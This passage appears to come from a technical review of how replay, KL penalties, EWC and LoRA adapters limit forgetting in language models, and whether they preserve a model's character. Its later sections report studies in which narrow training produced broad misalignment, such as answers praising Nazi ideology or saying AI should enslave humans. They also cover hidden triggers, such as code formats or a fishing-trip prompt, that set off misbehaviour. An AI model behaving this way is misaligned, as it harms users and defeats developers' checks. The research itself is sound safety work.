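Models that already follow instructions seem to need more protection. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as writing headlines or sympathetic replies. They replayed passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and sometimes added a KL penalty on the new prompts. The table gives the points lost on six general benchmarks, then the new-task gain on a 100-point similarity score, averaged over tasks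 and model sizes.

| Replay passages per new example | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 / 2.5 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 1.2 / 1.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 |
| One | 5.4 / 2.4 | 2.8 / 2.6 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.2 / 0.4 |
| Seven | 4.9 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

Replaying one passage per example cut forgetting by about two thirds, and replaying seven cut it only slightly more. A KL penalty of 0.01 preserved benchmark scores better than replay did, but it also reduced learning. Combining replay with a penalty of 0.001 kept all of the learning and left 2.8 points of forgetting. Larger models forgot more in this experiment, whereas Bethune and colleagues found that they forgot less. Without replay or a KL penalty, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's starting score.

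How much replay is needed therefore depends on the measure. After a short run, one percent replay can prevent most of the rise in loss on pretraining text. In Thede and colleagues' longer runs, a third of the training text had to be replayed to recover at least half of the lost accuracy. Riemer and colleagues' instruction-tuned models still lost five points when half of the training examples were replayed, perhaps because ordinary web pages give little practice in following instructions or writing code, skills that two of the benchmarks test.

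### Text that the model writes for itself

Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their pretraining data, so anyone else who wants to replay it needs a substitute. One option is to generate text with the model itself, since it learned during pretraining to produce text like its training documents.

*Forgetting in Language Models* first tested self-generated replay on a 2-million-parameter model that learned four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the current model and sampled examples of the earlier tasks from it. The model forgot nothing when it trained with these samples, whereas its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without them. The researchers then trained a 205-million-parameter model on web text, followed by mathematics. The KL form of replay worked about equally well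 on real and self-generated text, and the prediction form worked almost as well.

The most realistic test used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which the researchers trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced the start of a report on a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Applying the KL loss to such samples almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and science benchmarks, and so did applying it to the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. However, training the model to predict the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than using no replay. The researchers suggest that predicting this text forced the model to learn a new distribution, as in the example of tea and coffee.

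Other results show that neither outcome is certain. Riemer and colleagues found that the prediction form helped when used on substitute text. They also tried self-generated replay, but could not get samples varied enough to make a difference. Differences in sampling methods may explain some of the disagreement, because *Forgetting in Language Models* avoided prompts that might narrow the range of documents.

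Replay also cannot increase a model's capacity. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other, and replay only determined which one got worse. Developers train some current models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, and a model that learned throughout its deployment would keep raising that number. The evidence comes from very small models, but it suggests that replay could eventually protect old knowledge only by blocking new learning.

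### What replay leaves unprotected

Replay protects only what it samples. If one document in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 100,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of containing none. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect when a model forgets something that is not in the replay pool.

Protection also weakens when rehearsal stops. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tested a method that brings back problems a model has already solved during reinforcement learning and retires each one when the model passes a review. The model later made 16 attempts at each problem that had retired by step 200. It failed at least once on 11.5 percent of them, compared with 15.3 percent for a model trained without reviews.

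Some methods replay old prompts without the text that originally accompanied them. In *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) have the current model answer stored prompts from earlier tasks, score the new answers and apply a KL penalty only on those prompts. On MRCL, a five-task sequence in which reinforcement learning alone caused a great deal of forgetting, this method had the highest average final accuracy of those they compared at all three model sizes. It preserves success on tasks with checkable answers but does not rehearse human writing.

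Replaying pretraining text does little to anchor a model's behaviour in situations that the text does not describe. For example, if a deployed model supervised thousands of copies of itself, few pretraining documents would start the way its inputs do. New training would therefore largely determine how it behaves as a supervisor, and replay could affect that behaviour only through the weights that process both pretraining text and the new inputs.

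Even if replay perfectly preserved a model's predictions of old text, the Assistant's behavior could still change. Replay trains the model to predict documents, which look different from a conversation with an assistant from the first token. Llama 3.2's essay on Cinderella shows that the two can be separate, since the model could still write ordinary documents after post-training had turned it into an assistant. Similarly, a model might keep predicting human letters and arguments accurately while its Assistant became colder or more deceptive. A model can also predict a passage without sharing its author's outlook, since pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text by both honest and dishonest people.

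CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, refuses less and less often. Replaying forum threads about programming would probably do little to stop this, because the refusals happen in conversations with users. Its developer would have to replay such conversations or mix in examples of good conduct, and pretraining data mostly contains neither.

The replay studies above measured loss, knowledge and skills far more than character. InstructGPT's evaluation came closest to measuring character because it included truthfulness. Reinforcement learning generally made the models more truthful than GPT-3, but the smallest model trained with replay was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Replay may have helped to preserve the popular misconceptions that the test covers, since they are common in human text, but a single exception is weak evidence for this.

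### Dilution over a long deployment

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and the model then trains on another 90 trillion, of which 5 percent are replay. Replay contributes 4.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining text makes up 14.5 trillion of the 100 trillion, or 14.5 percent. Without replay it would make up 10 percent. In general, if P is the number of pretraining tokens, C the number of later tokens and r the replay share, the overall share is

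(P + r·C) / (P + C)

which approaches r as C grows. To keep pretraining text at half of the total in this example, the developer would need a replay share of 44 percent.

Each update responds to the current mixture, so old text's share of all tokens seen so far does not determine the model's behaviour. In Thede and colleagues' analysis, a replay share of r gives old text a weight of r/(1 − r) relative to new text once training converges. At 5 percent, the weight is 0.053, however many tokens came before. Steady replay at 5 percent might therefore keep the model good at predicting old text for a long time, but the original 10 trillion tokens would offer no lasting protection if replay stopped.

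The same analysis provides a standard for judging a 5 percent replay share. A learner that treated every token as equal evidence would weight old text by the ratio of old tokens to new ones. For Nemotron, with about 20 trillion pretraining tokens and 5 billion new ones, that weight would be about 4,000, so any practical replay share gives old text far less influence than equal treatment would. With 10 trillion old tokens and 85.5 trillion new ones, the weight would be 0.12, or a replay share of about 10 percent. Equal treatment would therefore make pretraining text a minor influence after enough new data, and a developer who wanted it to remain a major one would have to weight old tokens more heavily than new ones.

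These figures are illustrative, and no experiment described here approaches this scale. Ninety trillion tokens is 1,800 times the length of the longest run in *EvoLM*.

### Whether the replayed text is human

The calculation treats all pretraining text alike, but modern pretraining sets can include synthetic text, which language models have written or rephrased. Most developers keep their data private, so outsiders usually cannot work out how much is synthetic. If 20 percent were synthetic and replay sampled the set evenly, human text would make up 11.6 percent of the total in the example instead of 14.5 percent.

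A developer could replay only documents written before language models came into wide use. Nearly all of them would be human-written, but they would become increasingly out of date. Rehearsing old statements about who holds an office or which medicine doctors recommend could also slow the model's learning of the facts that replaced them.

Self-generated replay adds no human text. If the original 10 trillion tokens were all human, human text would stay at 10 percent of the total. What this replay preserves depends on which model writes it. In the experiment with four arithmetic and sorting tasks, the researchers froze a new copy before each task, so each round preserved the latest model, including any drift, much like a reference reset. If each round lost 5 percent of some manner of writing, only 36 percent of it would remain after 20 rounds, because each new set of samples would start from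 the reduced amount. Rare kinds of document are especially vulnerable. If they are absent from one set of samples, the next model may write them less often, which makes them more likely to be absent from later sets too.

A developer can avoid this by always sampling from the original base model. The samples would contain that model's errors, but these would not build up from round to round. Stored human documents have the further advantage that predicting them requires no reference model, so resetting the reference cannot change the training target. A developer who wants to preserve the pretrained prior therefore has reason to keep the original documents as well as the original weights.

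## Freezing, protecting and adding parameters

Replay needs old text, real or generated, in every round of training. Methods that restrict changes to the weights mostly don't need that text, because the weights already hold what the model learned from it. A developer can train every weight but penalise changes to the important ones, train a chosen subset and freeze the rest, or freeze the whole original network and train new weights beside it. Only the last two are parameter isolation in the strict sense, but the penalty is also meant to preserve what the model has learned.

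### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compare it to a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most to old tasks.

One way to find the right stiffness starts from KL divergence. Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to output y, and let training move the weights from θ* to θ* + Δ. Then

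KL(old‖new) = −E[ln p_θ*+Δ(y) − ln p_θ*(y)]

where E is the average over the old model's outputs. For a small Δ, the difference in log probabilities is approximately gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, where g contains the first derivatives of ln p_θ(y) with respect to the weights and H contains the second derivatives. The first term averages to zero, because the probabilities must always sum to one. For the same reason, the average of −H equals the average of ggᵀ, which is the Fisher information matrix F. The divergence is therefore

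KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to its weights. A weight has low Fisher information if nudging it hardly changes the log probability of any output the model generates.

The full matrix for a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, which has one number Fᵢ per weight. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

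where λ sets how much old behaviour counts. The same quadratic form describes how replaying a model's own pretraining text pulls it back towards its old weights. Replay recomputes that pull for every batch, while EWC estimates it once and then needs only two stored numbers per weight, its old value and its importance.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the formula from Bayes' rule, treating what the network learned from the old task as a prior over its weights for the new one. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) connects the two derivations by expanding the KL divergence between successive distributions over weights. Keeping only the diagonal terms gives EWC.

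The first tests of EWC used images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, networks lost accuracy on earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, whereas networks trained with EWC learned the second and retained the first. On sets of ten Atari games, agents without EWC never learned to play more than one game at a time. Agents with EWC learned several, though they scored lower than ten separate networks, one per game, would have.

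### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula is accurate only for small changes in the weights. Suppose one weight directly sets the log odds that a model refuses a request. That weight's Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the old refusal rate. The table compares the true divergence with EWC's estimate.

| Change in refusal rate | True KL(old‖new) | EWC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 88% | 0.0020 nats | 0.0019 nats |
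| 90% to 50% | 0.37 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 99.9% to 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.02 nats |

The estimate is good for the small change but much too low for the last one. When the old model almost always refuses, a small change to the weight barely alters its behaviour, so EWC assigns the weight little importance. In this example, EWC therefore gives the least protection to the firmest refusal. A real weight affects many outputs, and EWC might still protect it because of its effect on some of the others.

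Keeping only the diagonal causes a second error, because it ignores how weights act together. If 1,000 weights each push an output slightly in the same direction, moving all of them by the same amount changes the output 1,000 times as much as moving one. The true quadratic penalty is then a million times the penalty for moving one weight, but the diagonal version is only 1,000 times as large. Squaring also penalises small movements very little, which is why CPO, which protects the weights that moved most, penalises absolute movement instead.

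Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of such errors in their own agents. They added noise only to combinations of weights that, according to their Fisher estimate, had no effect on the output. The agent's score in the game Breakout fell as much as when they added noise to all the weights in inverse proportion to their estimated importance. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. Later practice may have made this worse, since *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the most common way to compute the Fisher information is cruder than a shortcut that optimisation researchers already criticise.

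EWC has other drawbacks for a deployed assistant. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that it performs poorly when the model isn't told which task it faces, and users rarely tell an assistant this. A developer must also decide how to handle the penalties as tasks accumulate. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies continual learning to physics simulations, warns that adding a penalty for each past task can make later tasks slower or harder to learn. Online EWC, a variant, keeps a single penalty centred on the latest weights, so its centre drifts with the model, just as a reference does when a developer keeps resetting it.

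Results in language models have been discouraging so far. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of continuing pretraining on a new subject and found that EWC reduced forgetting only by preventing much of the new learning. Carefully choosing the new training data led to less forgetting and more new learning than EWC did.

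### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable values, or 0.78 percent as many as W₀. In practice, BA is also multiplied by a fixed scaling factor. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding the scaled BA to W₀.

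The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use, but not the correction's size. For example, if B were a column of ones and A a row of 0.01s, this rank-1 adapter would have only 8,192 values but would add 0.01 to all 16.8 million entries of the matrix. An adapter with few parameters can therefore change a model's behaviour substantially, including its character.

Early evidence nevertheless suggested that adapters limit forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA on code and mathematics with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. The table shows average scores on three tests of common sense and science after training, so a higher score means less forgetting.

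| New training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, instruction examples | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instruction examples | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA had a clear advantage in code but almost none in mathematics at this high rank. It also had difficulty matching full fine-tuning at learning code, so it may have forgotten less only because it learned less.

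Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* using RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning when both had learned the new task equally well. But at high learning rates it forgot more, with no corresponding gain on the new task.

They traced the forgetting to what they call intruder dimensions. Any weight matrix is a sum of directions, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions, while LoRA often added strong new ones unlike any of the existing ones. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

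Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this account. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears, and its prediction was correct to within a factor of two in 82 percent of layers. Limiting each layer's update based on this prediction cut forgetting by 62 percent in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the new task. In a theoretical analysis, *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) finds that weaker regularisation lets an adapter fit the new task by a wider margin but also makes the adapter larger relative to the pretrained weights, which increases forgetting.

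A penalty on the adapter can also help. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA made a model lose a substantial part of its original skills, and that an EWC-like penalty recovered roughly 4 percentage points. The penalty worked better when the importance estimates drew on a broader range of old data, so the method still requires choosing what to protect.

The trade-off between learning and forgetting also remains. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained small text classifiers on several tasks in turn. LoRA forgot far less than full fine-tuning, but its final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5 percent against 64.5. The researchers also froze increasing shares of an ordinary network and found that forgetting fell sharply only once they had frozen more than about 95 percent of it.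 In a longer sequence, LoRA forgot almost nothing at first, then suddenly forgot much more when trained on one particular task, so low forgetting over the first few updates may be a poor predictor of forgetting after the next one.

### Training a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used the new text to choose which weights to train. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model had a memory layer in place of one ordinary layer. The memory has a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers, and the model retrieves only a few of them for each token, so texts about different subjects can use largely different weights.

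Training every slot that a new fact retrieved still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore ranked the slots with a formula from document search:

score = (slot's share of retrievals in this batch) · ln[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of background batches, 1,000 in the main experiments, and n is the number in which the slot was active. A slot that receives 0.2 percent of the batch's retrievals and was active in 10 background batches scores 0.002 × ln(1,001/11), or 0.009. A slot that was active in all 1,000 scores zero, however large its share of the batch's retrievals. Training updated only the 500 highest-scoring slots, about 0.05 percent of the memory, and froze everything else.

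The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, from paraphrases of each. The table shows how far this lowered its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of factual knowledge.

| Method | Drop in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other methods. Sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when the model was trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, although the other methods did better with these passages than they had with single facts.

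These percentages are drops from a low starting point, since the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions before training. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also explains part of the gap. Lin and colleagues used a simpler optimizer for sparse memory than for the other methods because they found it reduced forgetting further. But sparse memory also forgot less when all the methods used the same optimizer, and the simpler one did not give the others the same benefit.

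*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models and again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the models' mathematical reasoning. Both papers mainly taught the models facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in documents already works well, and that the method has yet to be tested on skills such as coding.

The background text determines what the method protects. When the researchers ranked slots using the trivia questions themselves as background instead of general web text, the model forgot significantly more. If letters of condolence are rare in the background sample, the slots that help the model write them will look safe to overwrite. The slots that support a manner of speaking used in every conversation might instead be active in most background batches and so stay frozen, but neither paper tested this.

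### Sparse changes from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged even when none are deliberately frozen. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. In most cases only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed, whereas imitation training had changed 85 to 94 percent. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged. The changes were spread over nearly every layer and were almost full-rank, unlike a LoRA update, which can alter every entry of a matrix but only along a few directions.

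The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on how small a difference is ignored. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences smaller than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) instead allowed for the precision of the number format used to store the weights, and found that between 36 and 92 percent were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after imitation training.

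Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent look the same afterwards. Models usually run in a 16-bit format that cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003. The training program adds up these small steps in a more precise copy of the weights, but it takes around 26 steps in the same direction to change such a weight in the running model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses the more precise format throughout.

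The sparsity also declines over long training. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked models of 1 and 4 billion parameters during reinforcement learning and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. A model that kept learning for years could change most of its weights, even if each update appeared to change very few.

Even a truly sparse update would not show that a model's behavior is unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86 percent of its weights unchanged during training, yet it became far better at mathematics and began to mix English with Chinese in its reasoning. The other 14 percent of its 671 billion weights is more than 90 billion. Each layer also feeds the next, so changing a few weights can alter the inputs to unchanged weights in later layers.

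Freezing most of a network can prevent almost none of the change that training would otherwise produce. After a full training run, Mukherjee and colleagues noted which weights had changed, returned to the starting model and trained only those weights, with all the others frozen. The final weights matched those from the full run to within 0.0001, and the test scores were equal or slightly better.

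Sparsity may still share a cause with reduced forgetting. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces, which also appeared to limit forgetting in on-policy training. They found that a KL penalty had little effect on sparsity.

### Recovering the original and behaving like it

If a developer freezes the original weights and stores all new learning in separate adapters, removing the adapters restores the original model exactly. But users talk to the model with its adapters attached, and that model can behave very differently from the original. Being able to restore the original is therefore not evidence that the model has stayed close to it, though people sometimes treat it that way.

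In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B-Base 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence, without revisiting earlier sets. In one version, O-LoRA, each set had its own adapter, and training discouraged the new adapter from overlapping with earlier ones. The original weights never changed. In another version, the researchers merged each finished adapter into the main weights before starting the next. They then tested the models on four benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge.

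| Model | After 100 sets of invented facts | After 100 sets of real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without additions | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Separate adapters attached (O-LoRA) | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Adapters merged into the weights | 13.0% | 13.4% |

With separate adapters, the original model was fully recoverable, but the model in use had lost more than 40 points, even though the researchers also used replay of self-generated text and a penalty on important weights. After a third curriculum of random symbol strings, both versions scored below 8 percent.

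The training was unusually intensive, with ten passes through each set so that the model would memorise it. The replay text was meant to preserve earlier answers rather than general skills. Less intensive updates would presumably do less damage. Separate adapters preserved more than merged ones, but Zhang and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish whether the separation was the reason.

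A developer who saves a copy of the original weights can easily restore them exactly after any kind of training. Separate adapters also allow the developer to remove one update and keep the rest. This works best for the most recent adapter. Later adapters learned their corrections while the earlier ones were attached, so removing an earlier one leaves a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

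Suppose CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, gets a new adapter each month, trained on its users' feedback, and each one makes it slightly less likely to refuse. After a year, the developer can restore the original refusals by removing all twelve adapters, but CodeBot would also lose everything it learned about programming that year. Being able to remove adapters is therefore most useful when someone notices a problem early.

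### When adapters accumulate

Developers often merge adapters into the base model because the merged model needs no more storage or compute than the original. Repeated merging can remove the protection against forgetting that a single adapter offers. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn and merged the adapter after each. LoRA had forgotten less than full fine-tuning on single tasks, but in this sequence it forgot more at every rank they tried, because each merge added new intruder dimensions.

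The lowest ranks did worst in that experiment, but *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that, in a simplified network that learns two tasks, raising the rank beyond a certain point keeps increasing forgetting without improving useful learning. The two results may both be correct, since they concern different networks and different numbers of merges, but together they make it hard to recommend a rank.

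Public adapters bring further risks. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, studied what Llama 3.1 8B forgets when a developer merges public adapters into it one after another. When they searched for the best strength for each adapter, the mathematics adapter worked best at −0.5, which means subtracting half of it instead of adding it. They also recommend checking that each adapter was made for the right base model and contains a real update, since two of four candidates for another model failed those checks.

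*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that image classifiers merged less successfully the longer each had trained on its own task, although higher-rank adapters reduced the effect. Reinforcement learning produces sparse updates, but this does not make them easy to combine. Wu and colleagues merged pairs of models and found that standard methods improved those trained by imitation but damaged those trained by reinforcement learning. The updates from separate runs pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' earlier finding that separate runs tend to change many of the same weights, because two runs can change the same weight in different ways.

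Merging can also disrupt a weight penalty. The penalty records which values in the old adapter mattered. Once the developer merges that adapter and starts a new one, the same positions have different functions, so the penalty constrains the wrong values. Zhang and colleagues found that a penalty of this kind helped less after merging in their random-symbol task, but they did not see this in their two natural-language tasks.

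Their best overall method nevertheless used merging, together with self-generated replay, a weight penalty and a KL penalty on the new prompts. A model trained this way retained 34.9 percent of what it had learned over 100 sets, compared with 1.2 percent for ordinary sequential training and 8.1 percent for the best single technique. Combining anchors slowed forgetting but did not stop it. Accuracy on a set of answers halved after 19 to 32 further sets, depending on the material.

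Keeping every adapter separate avoids merging but makes the system grow. At rank 16, each new adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds 0.78 percent to its size, so 128 adapters contain as many values as the original matrix, W₀. The sum of 256 adapters can have full rank, so it could be any 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, including one that cancels W₀ and replaces it with something unrelated. A developer who added one adapter a week would reach 256 in just under five years, with the original weights still frozen.

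## Whether the anchors preserve character

Tests of KL penalties, replay and parameter isolation mostly measure skills, through benchmark scores, loss on old text or success at earlier tasks. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly criticizes continual learning research in general for aiming its weight penalties and replay methods at preserving task performance rather than alignment.

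Harmless-looking training can change a model's character. *VISA* (2026) reports that training a model on factual material sharply shifted its scores on a four-part scale of values. Since 2025, several groups have measured refusals, harmful advice or personality traits directly, and some also tested an anchor. Nearly all of this work concerns safety, so it covers only part of character.

### Emergent misalignment

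The most striking changes of character come from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broad bad conduct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to a set of harmless questions unrelated to code. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training.

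These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only refusals could miss the change. Stopping training early was not a simple remedy, because in an open model that the researchers tested every ten steps, misalignment began to climb after about 40 steps, while the model was still getting better at the coding task.

Confining the update to a few weights does not prevent emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA update.

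### Defences during training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to prevent this misalignment while a model trains on harmful data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters on four sets of about 5,400 subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. They then asked the trained models 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence.

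One defence was a KL penalty towards the original instruction-tuned model, measured only on the harmful training examples. Another penalised the distance between the two models' internal activations. A third mixed in ordinary instruction-following conversations, equal to 5 percent of the training data. The researchers chose these conversations at random or by a score that favoured answers much more probable under an aligned model than under deliberately misaligned ones.

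They also tried two methods that are not anchors. One added a persona vector for "evil" to the network's activations during training, so that training would shift the weights less toward that trait. The other used an inoculation prompt during training that described the model as a malicious assistant.

The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers about the subject it was trained on, which indicates how much it learned from the data.

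| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Harmful, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random conversations | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected conversations | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

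The KL penalty cut general misalignment by more than 90 percent on every dataset, even though it measured divergence only on the training examples. This is some of the best evidence that a penalty measured on new training prompts can protect character on other prompts. Part of the protection came from the model learning less, since harmful answers in the trained subject also fell by almost half. Mixing in selected conversations protected the model about as well without reducing learning. The activation penalty had no effect at any strength tested, although a much stronger one might have worked.

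The ranking of the defences changed in a model with 32 billion parameters. Without a defence, the model gave misaligned answers to 30 percent of the general questions. The KL penalty reduced that to 2.8 percent, and selected conversations reduced it to 4.5 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between defences are uncertain.

On harmless tasks, how much the KL penalty hindered learning depended on the task. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra exercise in which the signs for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swap meanings. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the three harder versions to between 30 and 38 percent, but with the penalty it stayed at 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did not hinder the model in learning to answer questions in Faroese, which it could not do before. One possible reason is that the algebra exercise required answers to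 which the original model gave very low probability, whereas Faroese was only unfamiliar. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model improved from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty and to 88 percent with β at 0.1, but fell to 61 percent with β at 1.0.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment only while it was applied. After a little further training without the penalty, the misalignment spread. Broad misalignment also required a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one subject alone. If that is generally true, penalising the size of weight changes might favour broad misalignment over narrow misalignment.

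### Harmless data and hidden misalignment

Most updates to a deployed model would come from ordinary work, so an anchor's effect on harmless data matters at least as much. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with six different training objectives, and measured how far they endorsed the "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Endorsement generally rose with more training, and the rise was clear under ordinary imitation training after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Models trained with a KL penalty showed no statistically significant drift at any training length, though their skills also improved more slowly.

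This supports the penalty, but a questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts. The penalty also did not reliably protect against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Averaged over all training lengths, jailbreaks succeeded against the mathematics-trained models 11.5 percent of the time with a KL penalty and 8.5 percent with ordinary imitation training. All the models in this study used LoRA, so adapters alone did not prevent the drift in personality.

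A more serious problem for defences that mix in good data is that the data can hide misalignment without removing it, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 2.1 percent of the time. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in the training data. With this instruction, and only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31 percent of the time.

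The trigger can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. When the poisoned recipes made up 20 percent of the data, GPT-4o answered general questions normally but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on good data afterwards did not reliably help either. Some models that had learned to write insecure code still misbehaved when a prompt resembled code, even after 10,000 further examples of good behavior.

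This weakens the case for mixed-in conversations in Kaczér and colleagues' study, because the main results pool several question formats and a low average could hide a higher rate in the format closest to the training data. It also matters for replay in general, because the model can learn to behave as it did in the old conversations only in similar situations, while behaving differently at work.

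### Character over successive updates

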